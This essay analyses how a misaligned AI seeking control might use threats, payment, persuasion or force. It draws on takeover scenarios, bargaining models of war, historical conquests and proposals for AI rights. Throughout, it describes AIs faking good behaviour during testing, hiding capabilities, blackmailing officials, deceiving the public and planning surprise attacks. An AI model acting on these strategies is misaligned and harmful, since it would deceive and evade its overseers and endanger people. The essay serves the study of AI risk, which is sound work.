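# Would an AI Seeking Control Use Coercion, Persuasion or Incentives?

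## Coercion, incentives and persuasion: what they are and when a takeover would need them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. Such a system would have to deal with several billion people who might get in its way, some of whom it might need. It could threaten them, pay them, persuade them, or reach a point where it no longer needed anything from them. Which of these is likely matters for defence, because a government that watches only for weapons will miss an AI that gains influence by hiring people.

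The AI in these scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes this from ordinary malfunction. A trading system that misjudges a share price still has the right goal, whereas a misaligned system competently pursues the wrong one, more like an employee who steals from the firm than one who gives a bad presentation. Many kinds of misalignment wouldn't threaten anyone's control. Carlsmith imagines a power-grid controller that sends electricity to one town and neglects another during certain storms. This does harm, but the system doesn't try to stop engineers from correcting it.

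The worry is about AI systems that plan ahead and understand their own situation. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so a system that plans towards a goal has a reason to acquire them even if nobody asked it to. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith points to a rudimentary case in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize the blocks and ramps in the arena and lock them in place.

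Critics reply that many intelligent people show little appetite for power, and that human ambition comes from an evolutionary history which AI systems do not share. Carlsmith answers the first point by saying that gaining power usually takes more effort than it is worth. Few people will devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The point about evolution does not undermine the argument, which rests on the usefulness of power and needs no inherited drive. It does suggest a way to avoid the problem, because developers choose how to train their systems and may manage to train them away from such plans. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Even an AI with the motive would have to weigh the chance of failing and what it would lose by failing.

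An AI that wanted control could seek it by different methods. Carlsmith's list of ways to obtain human labour includes payment, promises, persuasion and coercion.

### What each means changes

Someone deciding whether to obey weighs what they get for complying against their outside option, which is what they can expect if they refuse or leave. Coercion lowers the outside option by threatening to make the person worse off if they refuse. An incentive raises the reward for complying. Persuasion can work without changing the real rewards and penalties, by changing what the person believes about them or what the person wants. Honest argument and deception both count as persuasion here.

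Social scientists have used similar divisions for decades. In 1961 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni sorted organisations by whether they relied on coercive, material or moral power over their members. In 1983 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith divided power into "condign", "compensatory" and "conditioned", roughly punishment, payment and belief. In 1989 another economist, Kenneth Boulding, divided it into threat, exchange and what he called love. Gleditsch explains in *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding's Three Faces of Power* that by love Boulding meant getting people to act through identification, respect or legitimacy. That is broader than changing someone's mind with an argument. Loyalty, for example, can keep people cooperating after anyone has stopped arguing with them.

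Coercion is the hardest of the three to define. Philosophers often use the word for physical force as well as threats, according to Kiener's encyclopedia survey, *Coercion*. The difference matters for takeovers because force moves or confines a body, while a threat works only if the victim acts. An AI that killed everyone would have used force without coercing anyone through threats, and it would have got no work out of them. Some philosophers also reserve "coercion" for illegitimate threats, so that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce. The neutral sense, which includes legitimate threats, is more useful for predicting what an AI would do.

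Whether a proposal makes someone "worse off" depends on what it is compared with. Kiener retells philosopher Robert Nozick's case of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and offers to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. An AI that controlled the food supply and fed only those who worked would raise the same question. The sensible test for such cases is what people could have expected if the controller had left their options alone. By that test, the AI is making a threat, even though workers get food in return.

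### The same task, three ways

Suppose a person will do a task only if it leaves them at least as well off as refusing. The task costs them $99 in effort and refusing costs nothing, so they refuse. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) uses these figures to show that a $100 reward and a $100 threat have the same effect on the decision. A lie can also have this effect if it convinces the person that a third party will pay them $100 for finishing, because they then expect to come out $1 ahead.

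| Means | Person expects from complying | Person expects from refusing | Where the person ends up | What the controller spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$99 | $0 | $0, having refused | Nothing |
| $100 payment | +$1 | $0 | +$1 | $100 every time |
| $100 threat | −$99 | −$100 | −$99 | Watching, and punishing those who refuse |
| Imaginary $100 prize | +$1 | $0 | −$99 | Making the lie believable and keeping it so |

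A better outside option raises the amount that all three methods require. If the person could make $30 elsewhere, the payment, the threat and the imaginary prize must each reach $129.

Whether there is an overall gain depends on what the task is worth to the controller. Suppose it is worth $150. With payment, the controller gains $50 and the person gains $1. With a threat, the controller gains $150, less the cost of enforcement, and the person loses $99. Before enforcement costs, the total gain is $51 either way, because the threat only shifts $100 from the person to the controller. Now suppose the task is worth $60. No controller would pay $100 for it, but one who could enforce a threat at little cost would still demand it, gaining $60 while the person loses $99. The controller's private gain is then positive, but the social gain, which includes the threatened person's loss, is negative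 $39. Economists have built a formal model of labour coercion on much the same comparison.

All this assumes that the controller sees everything. If it checks only one person in ten, a shirker will usually get away with it, so the threat has to be ten times larger, about $990, to be as effective. A reward that goes only to people the controller has checked must also be ten times larger. Mistakes weaken both methods too. By Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's formula, a controller that misjudges a tenth of the people who obey and a tenth of those who don't needs a reward or threat of about $124 for the $99 task, even if it checks everybody. A controller's monitoring cost is what it spends to find out whether people are following its instructions.

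The main difference between rewards and threats is that a controller must give a reward each time someone complies but carry out a threat only when someone refuses. If rewarding a person and punishing a person take the same resources, threats use fewer resources overall once more than half of the people obey. A threat that isn't carried out can also be reused on the next person. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010) named this the multiplication effect in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*. In their later survey, they describe a dictator with a single bullet who visits all seven billion people in turn and offers each one slavery or death. Everyone chooses slavery, so he can threaten all of them with the same bullet.

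The dictator's threat works only if people face him one at a time and cannot agree to refuse together, since the bullet can kill only one of them. The threat also has to be believable, which requires a working gun. A controller who threatens many people needs enforcers as well, meaning the guards, soldiers, police or machines that carry out the threats. Finally, people need some assurance that obedience will spare them, because a threat gives them no reason to comply if they expect punishment whatever they do.

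Deception also scales, because one false story can reach millions of people with little extra effort. But a worker who is promised a false reward finds out when it doesn't arrive, so lying is a poor way to get someone to do a job every week. Honest persuasion avoids this problem, but it is available only to a controller whose case holds up under scrutiny, and a misaligned AI may not have such a case.

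### Mixtures

A controller can offer someone at most everything it owns, and can threaten them with at most the loss of everything they have. Combining the two creates a bigger difference between the outcomes of obeying and refusing than either could alone, which is one reason real controllers rarely use just one.

Coercion, incentives and persuasion can be combined. A blackmailer who wants a confidential file may threaten to expose a clerk's past and also offer $5,000. Tax collectors rely on the threat of fines and prison, but the state also spends some of the money on roads and schools and tries to convince citizens that paying is fair. Most people pay without being visited by a bailiff. In prison labour, the wage is an incentive, but prisoners can't work for anyone else, so a very low wage is enough. In the example above, locking up a person who could have made $30 elsewhere cuts the price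 of the task from $129 to $99. Kiener reports the philosopher David Zimmerman's view that such an offer is coercive when the person making it is also blocking the alternatives. Kiener adds that prisoners may come to feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks, in which case even a polite request carries a threat.

Boulding thought that the kinds of power were normally mixed. In Gleditsch's summary, each kind is usually insufficient on its own. Armies, for example, rely on threats, but they fight well only if the soldiers will act as a team. An AI might likewise pay its engineers, deceive the public and threaten a few officials at the same time.

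### Getting work and stopping resistance

A controller wants people to do work, such as designing chips, repairing power lines, signing documents and guarding other people. It also wants them not to resist by shutting it down, sabotaging the factory or organising a revolt. A method that achieves one of these aims well can fail badly at the other.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* that threats suit simple demands that everyone can meet, while rewards suit complex work. Their reason is what they call the specification problem. A ruler who orders everyone to compose good music does not know who is capable of it, and will end up punishing people who tried and failed. The same goes for an order to find the flaw in a chip design. If an engineer finds nothing, the controller cannot easily tell whether the engineer was idle or unlucky, or whether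 the design has no flaw. A reward avoids this problem because people who cannot do the work just go without it. The paper suggests that this may be why Roman masters used punishment for plain physical tasks and rewards for slaves who ran businesses.

A prohibition is often far easier to check. "Do not enter the data centre" means the same thing to everyone, obeying it takes no skill, and a breach tends to set off an alarm. Most people comply by staying at home, so the controller seldom has to carry out the threat. Rewards work badly for prohibitions because they have to go to everyone who complies. States punish thieves rather than paying every citizen who doesn't steal. Paying eight billion people $100 each to leave an AI alone would cost it $800 billion each time.

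That claim has exceptions. Some labour is easy to count, such as bricks laid or sacks filled, and some resistance is hard to see, because a person quietly planning sabotage looks much like one doing nothing. People also have more than two possible responses to a threat. Boulding, in *Perspectives on Violence*, lists four: submission, defiance, flight and counter-threat. A controller that wants submission has to prevent the other three. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in their case for threats, rule out flight by assuming that the citizen cannot leave the country and the slave cannot run away.

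The two aims overlap when a controller depends on the people it controls, because stopping work is then a form of resistance. Gleditsch credits writers on non-violence with the insight that power depends on compliance, and that an autocracy can collapse when enough people stop complying.

### What an AI would need from people, and when

An AI's dependence on people would change over the course of a takeover. In the early stage it still runs on hardware that people own, power and repair, and they can shut it down. Above all, it needs them to leave it running. It may also want money, computing power and access to more systems. Open threats are risky at this stage because they reveal hostile intent to the people who can shut it down, although privately blackmailing one person with something to hide is less risky. Payment, persuasion and ordinary good behaviour attract less notice. Carlsmith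 argues that a misaligned system with long-term goals would have reason to be useful and reassuring during testing, so that its developers put it to work. Secrecy has limits, however, because an independent industrial base requires large, visible plants, and a single chip factory costs billions of dollars.

The contest stage begins when the AI competes for power and could still lose. It now needs a lot of help from people such as technicians, suppliers and perhaps soldiers and officials, and it needs its opponents to stay divided or hesitate. It may have weapons to threaten people with, but an engineer under threat can defect to the other side, which makes coercion risky. Carlsmith expects defenders to have AI systems of their own by then, and several misaligned systems might be competing or cooperating. Published takeover scenarios differ greatly over how long this stage lasts. It would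 barely occur if the AI won within hours or if people handed over control piece by piece.

In the holding stage, the AI has won and must keep control. No rival power is left to shelter defectors, so people's outside options are largely whatever the AI allows. It must prevent revolt for as long as people can mount one. Whether it also needs their work depends on its independence, the share of its full output that it could produce without human labour or institutions. An AI with low independence must feed, train and motivate a workforce, and a general strike could cripple it. A fully independent AI would lose nothing from a strike and only needs people not to interfere.

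## The case that an AI would take control by force

Most published takeover scenarios end in violence. Until then, the AI gets what it wants from people mainly by deceiving them, paying them and being useful to them.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with "cognitive superpowers". According to Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), these included hacking, making money, manipulating people and developing weapons that could overpower human armies. Karnofsky argued that an AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to take control. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022),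 described an AI that behaves well while its developers control it and launches a coup once it expects to succeed.

Later scenarios have more detailed plots. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, published in 2025, a misaligned AI becomes the US government's most trusted adviser, and its successor kills almost everyone in 2030. Also in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book about an AI called Sable. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells Sable's story. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two misaligned AIs arm themselves and then negotiate with an aligned one.

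| Scenario | Early stage | Contest stage | Holding stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | Faked obedience; allies won by lies, blackmail and promises | Weapons, hacking, threats to leaders | People "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained" |
| Cotra | Good behaviour, with lies where they pay | Coup or uprising | AI defends its control, if necessary by killing |
| AI 2027 | Good advice, lobbying, favours, perhaps rare blackmail | Hardly any open contest; high wages for building factories | Generous income for all, then extermination |
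| SuperSummary | Theft, blackmail, bribes, paid freelance work | Sabotage of rival AIs; a plague that only the AI can treat | Robots replace a shrinking workforce |
| AI Futures Project | Hidden goals; escape by letting hackers steal it | Help for governments, propaganda, threats of war | Negotiated split, enforced by a jointly built AI |

In AI 2027, hardly anyone obeys the AI out of fear. At the end of 2027 it could plausibly launch a coup, but it doesn't, because people could probably still "pull the plug". Workers build its factories for very high salaries. Its successor lets people live in comfort even after they can no longer resist, and later kills them with biological weapons to take their land.

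Sable's plague comes closer to coercion because it uses violence to make people dependent on Sable, though Sable gets their cooperation by deceiving them. The virus gives its victims up to twelve kinds of cancer, and Sable's models design the cures, so Sable can choose whom to save, including the workers who keep its datacentres running. Telling people to obey or go untreated would plainly be a threat, but the victims don't know that Sable made the disease, and they willingly give it every AI chip in the world because they believe it is helping.

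Open threats matter most in the 2026 scenario. The two misaligned AIs, which put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, tell the aligned AI that they will use conventional and biological weapons unless it agrees to a deal. They want a concession from a rival power and have no plan to run a workforce by fear. Karnofsky's word "enslaved" suggests large-scale forced labour, but he doesn't say in his essay what work the slaves would do. The objection that forced labour is inefficient therefore doesn't apply to most of these scenarios, because the AIs in them use violence to get rid of opposition and rarely to get work done.

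### Why an AI might strike

People are dangerous to a misaligned AI because they can switch it off or build another one. *But why would the AI kill us?* compares this to the military danger of leaving "clever antagonists" behind you. People with no hope of winning a war might still train a rival AI with different goals, which could compete with the first for everything it wants. Paying people to cooperate leaves them able to do this later, and no court could hold either side to the deal.

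Force also has the advantage of surprise, whereas an open threat would give people time to organise. In AI 2027, an infection spreads silently through major cities until a chemical spray triggers it, and most people die within hours, before anyone can call a strike or shut down a datacentre.

This depends on the defenders being helpless. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the attack would be far from certain to work if both sides had powerful AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI strikes after it has captured the government and merged with its only serious rival. An AI that attacked during the contest stage would face defenders with AI-designed tests, vaccines and filters, and a failed attack would reveal its intentions to everyone.

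The material gain from killing people may also be tiny. One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a guess that it would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The reply still gives a roughly 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, partly because very fast industrial growth could wreck the human habitat as a side effect. If the guess about resources is roughly right, gaining resources is a weak motive for deliberate killing, and the case for force rests on security as the motive.

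### Why wars happen when a deal would be cheaper

Whether an AI would fight also depends on what it could get without fighting. Political scientists study this choice with the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon developed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides want. They could both be better off if they divided what they were fighting over beforehand, roughly as the war would have divided it, so the model has to explain why they sometimes fight anyway.

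Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If the AI has a 30% chance of winning, fighting would get it 24 on average and humanity 56. Both sides would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI between 24 and 44, a range equal to the 20 that war would destroy.

These sums follow the version of the model in the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* They assume that each side acts as a single player and cares only about its average share, that the resources can be split in any proportion, that both sides agree on the odds, and that any deal will hold. They also count defeat as zero, although most people would consider extinction far worse than losing their property. Fear of extinction makes humanity willing to give up more, which widens the range of possible deals.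 In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs obtain three quarters of the universe beyond Earth even though they would probably lose an all-out war, because the aligned AI wants to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything.

Fearon found essentially two ways in which rational leaders could fail to reach such a deal. One is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the AI has kept some abilities hidden and puts its chance of winning at 60%, while humanity puts it at 30%. The AI now wants at least 48 and humanity wants at least 56, which adds up to 104 when there is only 100 to share. When war is this destructive, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds humanity's estimate by more than 25 percentage points. The AI could try to close the gap by showing what it can do, but humanity might suspect a bluff or take the demonstration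 as a reason to shut it down.

The other obstacle is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal, which can cause war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. The AI's chance of winning a war is 10% now and will be 90% next year. A war this year would settle who gets both years' resources and would destroy a fifth of them.

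If humanity attacks now, it can expect 90% of 160, which is 144. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 this year and 28 next year, because by then the AI could expect 72 from a war and would accept no less. Waiting is therefore worth at most 128, so humanity attacks. A war now is worth only 16 to the AI, so it would gladly promise humanity 60 next year to prevent one, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

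Robert Powell gives the general reason in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). To avoid a war, the weaker side must promise the stronger side at least as much as the stronger side could secure by using its power now. If power shifts far and fast enough, the side that was once weak will certainly want to break that promise. Powell applies the same reasoning to disputes over things that affect future power and to surprise attacks. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that it applies to surprise attacks because a side that doesn't strike first lets its opponent do so, which amounts to a sudden loss of power.

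Under this model, an AI that expects to grow stronger should wait, unless it thinks people are about to act against it. In AI 2027, the final AI waits an unusually long time before its betrayal because each delay improves its odds. In the 2026 scenario, the misaligned AIs provoke a crisis because the United States has more computing power and its aligned AI will soon overtake them. A developer that replaces its AIs every few months might give each one a similar reason to act soon, if that AI cared about what happened after its retirement.

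According to Powell, war can also start because deterring an enemy forever may take more resources than trying to eliminate it. Suppose that guarding against humanity would take 1% of an AI's output each year, while a war would use up a fifth of one year's output. After twenty years, guarding would have taken as much output as the war. An AI with very long-term plans could therefore attack people who pose little immediate danger, although it would have less reason to do so if guarding took very little output or if it might lose the war.

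### Whether AI and humanity could reach a deal

Goldstein argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Benchmark scores do not show how likely either side is to win a war, and no such war has ever been fought. Some weapons would affect only one side, such as nerve agents, which harm people but not servers. Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone need not cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But AIs and people may analyse the same evidence differently, and leaders who think of AI as a mere tool may not believe that it could beat them.

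The odds would also keep changing, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may help to improve their successors. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often keep adjusting a deal if power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are the bigger danger. Some compromises would themselves cause a jump. For example, if an AI accepts an off switch, people gain the power to overrule it on everything else they have agreed.

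Even if war broke out, the two sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both fight without limits. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these numbers, restraint makes sense only for a side that thinks its opponent is more likely than not to show restraint too. Human armies base that expectation on things they share, such as borders, civilians and the rule against using nuclear weapons. An AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and its datacentres may stand inside human cities.

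This is a good argument that violence could break out, but weaker evidence that an AI would choose violence to take control. In the model, when the AI is the rising power, humanity is the side with a reason to start the war. The model also assumes that both sides know they are in a dispute. The AI in AI 2027 avoids the bargaining problem for years by hiding the dispute from people.

The argument also applies only to a middle range of power. Goldstein says that such models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Suppose an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources. In theory, a deal could still be better than war for both sides, but it would leave humanity with between 1% and 2% of the resources, and nothing would stop the AI from taking that later.

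Goldstein thinks people could reduce the danger by measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and expanding trade with AIs. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have borders to respect. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, is more optimistic and argues that AIs would prefer compromise to the losses of war.

In the 2026 scenario, the AIs solve the commitment problem by designing a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their agreement. Until it is ready, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and inspect the rest. The AIs can trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, whereas most world leaders don't know that the agreement divides up space. Such an enforcer might keep the peace between AIs, but it would protect people only if they, or an AI they had good reason to trust, could check what it was built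 to do.

### Small forces that conquered large societies

If a few hundred soldiers could conquer an empire, a small group of AIs might not need overwhelming strength to take over. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a modest advantage in technology and cunning can be enough. He says he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI, but the cases still show what the conquerors did besides fighting.

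Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him until its inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. By the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of them too.

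Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He got close to the emperor by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him captive. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. He could control an empire by threatening one man because so many people took orders from the emperor. Pizarro later killed the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals and ruled through puppets. One puppet, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spain did not gain full control until 1572.

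Critics of the comparison point to disease. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but changed his mind after reading three long histories. His best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and some of his enemies had more cannons. But he too relied on local allies, and he aimed to hold ports rather than rule empires.

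The argument may also count only the conquests that succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so he has not left out a series of failures against similar targets. But expeditions against smaller societies did fail. Pánfilo de Narváez's Spanish expedition landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four reached Mexico alive.

The East India Company, a London trading firm, depended less on hostages and more on pay. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, around two thirds of them Indian, against some 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fighting. In 1765 the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped to pay for more soldiers to conquer other Indians. By the early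 nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indians serving for wages.

Nobody can say exactly how much of each conquest came from force, but the Europeans could not have supplied that force alone in any of them. They needed violence to win battles and put down revolts, but they gained most of their soldiers through alliances, bribes and wages, and Pizarro used deception to get close to the emperor. Kokotajlo draws a similar lesson for AI when he suggests imagining a war between ordinary people and people with AI advisers that ends with the advisers in charge. An AI in the contest stage could recruit in the same way, by offering money or weapons to people who already had enemies.

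Hired enforcers can turn on their employer. In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied. Britain crushed the revolt, but its government took over the rule of India from the Company the following year. An AI that hired human soldiers would run the same risk until it had machines to replace them.

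## The case that an AI would trade, pay or tax

An AI that wanted resources might do better by earning them than by fighting for them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. If AIs could own property and sell their work, he argues, even one that cared only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A more capable AI would earn more and have even less need to seize power. A takeover attempt might fail, and each ally the AI recruited could expose the attempt. Even a successful takeover would destroy some of what the AI hoped to gain.

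An AI that could easily defeat humanity would have less to fear from people, and so less to gain by defeating them. The usual reply is that people remain dangerous as long as they can build a rival AI.

The argument doesn't require AIs to share human values. As a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out, the advantage of a deal over a war depends little on what each side wants.

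The more an AI could get lawfully, the better its odds must be before a takeover is worth attempting. Suppose that the world's resources are worth 100 and that a takeover would destroy 20 of that, leaving the AI with 80 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If it could earn 40 lawfully, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it could earn only 4, a chance above 5% would be enough. An AI that expects its owner to delete it has nothing to lose by trying. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game with a similar turning point. Trust between people and an AI can last while the AI would lose by fighting, but once the AI would no longer lose, conflict is the only equilibrium.

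An AI can also use lawfully acquired wealth to fund a later takeover, much as happens in AI 2027. Good behaviour in the early stage is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do in the holding stage.

### Contracts between people and AIs

AI systems currently can't own anything. Companies own them and may delete or retrain them at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this pushes people and AIs towards conflict. In their model, people and a misaligned AI of roughly human-level power each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down counts as an attack.

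If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI with punishment would add little deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't work either, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI could offer a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack, and the two can keep trading.

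This total leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting would generally just raise the number of trades needed. But discounting also limits the value of even an endless series of trades. The series is worth more than 5,000 only if each trade is worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year from now at at least about 80% of the same gain today. Most investors are more patient than that, but an AI that expected its developer to replace it within months might not be.

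Trade also leaves some risk of a surprise attack. A side that expects the other to attack should still attack first, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would reduce this risk too, by showing AIs that people intended to cooperate.

Contracts would be of little use to an AI without property rights, since anyone could confiscate its earnings. It would also need the right to sue people who damaged it. Otherwise people could coerce it into accepting their terms by threatening to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, because AIs could use these to become much stronger quickly or in secret.

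In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) goes further and proposes making it a crime to delete an AI that qualifies for legal protection. Sekatskaya argues that an AI whose survival and property were secure would find violent takeover inefficient, and that other AIs would have reason to help suppress one that tried it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right against deletion would be enough by itself. They argue that people would have trouble making a credible promise to respect the right as AIs grew stronger, and that the right, unlike trade, would not create new wealth that both sides would lose by fighting.

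Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the people in both cases depended on human workers and customers, and a powerful AI might not. People might also break a trading arrangement with AIs. If AIs came to own most of the world's capital within a few years, governments would be tempted to tax it away, and the AIs would expect this.

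### Law for people with nothing to sell

Law might protect people even after their work had lost its value. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values or offer them jobs. If robots settled disputes with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

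The robots would need a reason to keep applying that law to people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the premise that robbing someone is profitable if their property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything they would produce with it. Barnett gives two reasons why AIs might not rob people even then. Robbery would weaken the rule of law, which the AIs also rely on, and each AI will one day be obsolete and at the mercy of newer ones.

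Both reasons assume that AIs would see theft from people as a threat to themselves. Human conquerors have often not seen theft from others that way. The Spaniards broke their treaties with the allies who had helped them conquer Mexico but kept enforcing contracts with one another.

### What might restrain an AI that no court could control

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) first assumes that governments can punish an AI, then removes people's protections. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips.

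| Case | What might restrain the AI | If the restraint works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can punish the AI | Fear of sanctions | It buys the zinc | It steals |
| Several strong AIs compete | People can move to a rival | It takes part of the output | It takes everything, and people leave |
| One AI dominates | Its interest in future output | It taxes | It takes everything, and people produce less |
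| An AI gets only one chance to take | People have made little worth stealing | It pays in advance | It ignores people |

Sanctions work only if people would impose them. Suppose an AI could buy zinc or steal it, that the theft would do $50 million of harm, and that recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost $20 million. People would punish the theft, and the AI expects this, so it buys the zinc. If recovery and punishment cost $80 million, people would not punish the theft, and the AI would steal. A real government might still punish at a loss to deter later thefts. In either case, the AI would buy the zinc only because people threaten to punish it for stealing.

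In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move some of their production to a rival AI that takes less. If the local AI takes everything, they leave and its future income falls. It may do better by "skimming", taking little enough that they stay. This restraint disappears if the AIs collude. An AI that can take whatever it likes could presumably also stop people from leaving.

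### Why a bandit might settle down and tax

In the third case, one AI dominates and people cannot escape it. Thompson bases this case on work by the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in 1993 why people might prefer a resident tyrant to wandering bandits. A bandit who passes through a village once takes all he can carry, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. Villagers who expect this have little reason to produce more than they can eat or hide. A "stationary bandit", Olson's term for one who settles down and drives off the others, can do better by taking only part of each harvest, because the villagers then keep planting.

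Such a ruler even has a reason to improve the village. If he takes half of everything it produces, he profits from any irrigation that raises output by more than $2 for each $1 he spends. But he sets the tax to maximize his own revenue. Suppose the village would produce 100 without a tax, and output falls by one for every percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most at a 50% rate, which reduces output to 50 and leaves 25 for him and 25 for the villagers. Some armed groups have settled down to tax people in much this way.

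Olson's ruler behaves well only if he expects to stay in power. If he expects to lose it soon, he has a reason to seize whatever he can, like a wandering bandit. Thompson turns this into a condition on the AI's patience. Let *S* be what the AI gains by seizing everything now, *T* the tax it could collect each year, and *s* what it could take each year after a seizure, when people have less reason to work. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain this year.

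Taxing forever is worth

*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *δ*)

Seizing everything now and taking what is left in later years is worth

*S* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

The AI should tax if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δS* + *δs*, which rearranges to

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose that *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. Seizing everything brings in 60 more this year but 30 less in every later year. The threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 to the AI and seizing is worth 190. With a discount factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing is worth 110, so the AI takes everything.

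Thompson expects a digital AI to pass this test because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the short term, so that they have less interest in gaining power. If Thompson's reasoning is right, this could backfire, because such an AI would have more reason to take everything at once if it became powerful anyway. A patient AI might promise to cap its taxes so that people would produce more, although nobody could enforce the promise.

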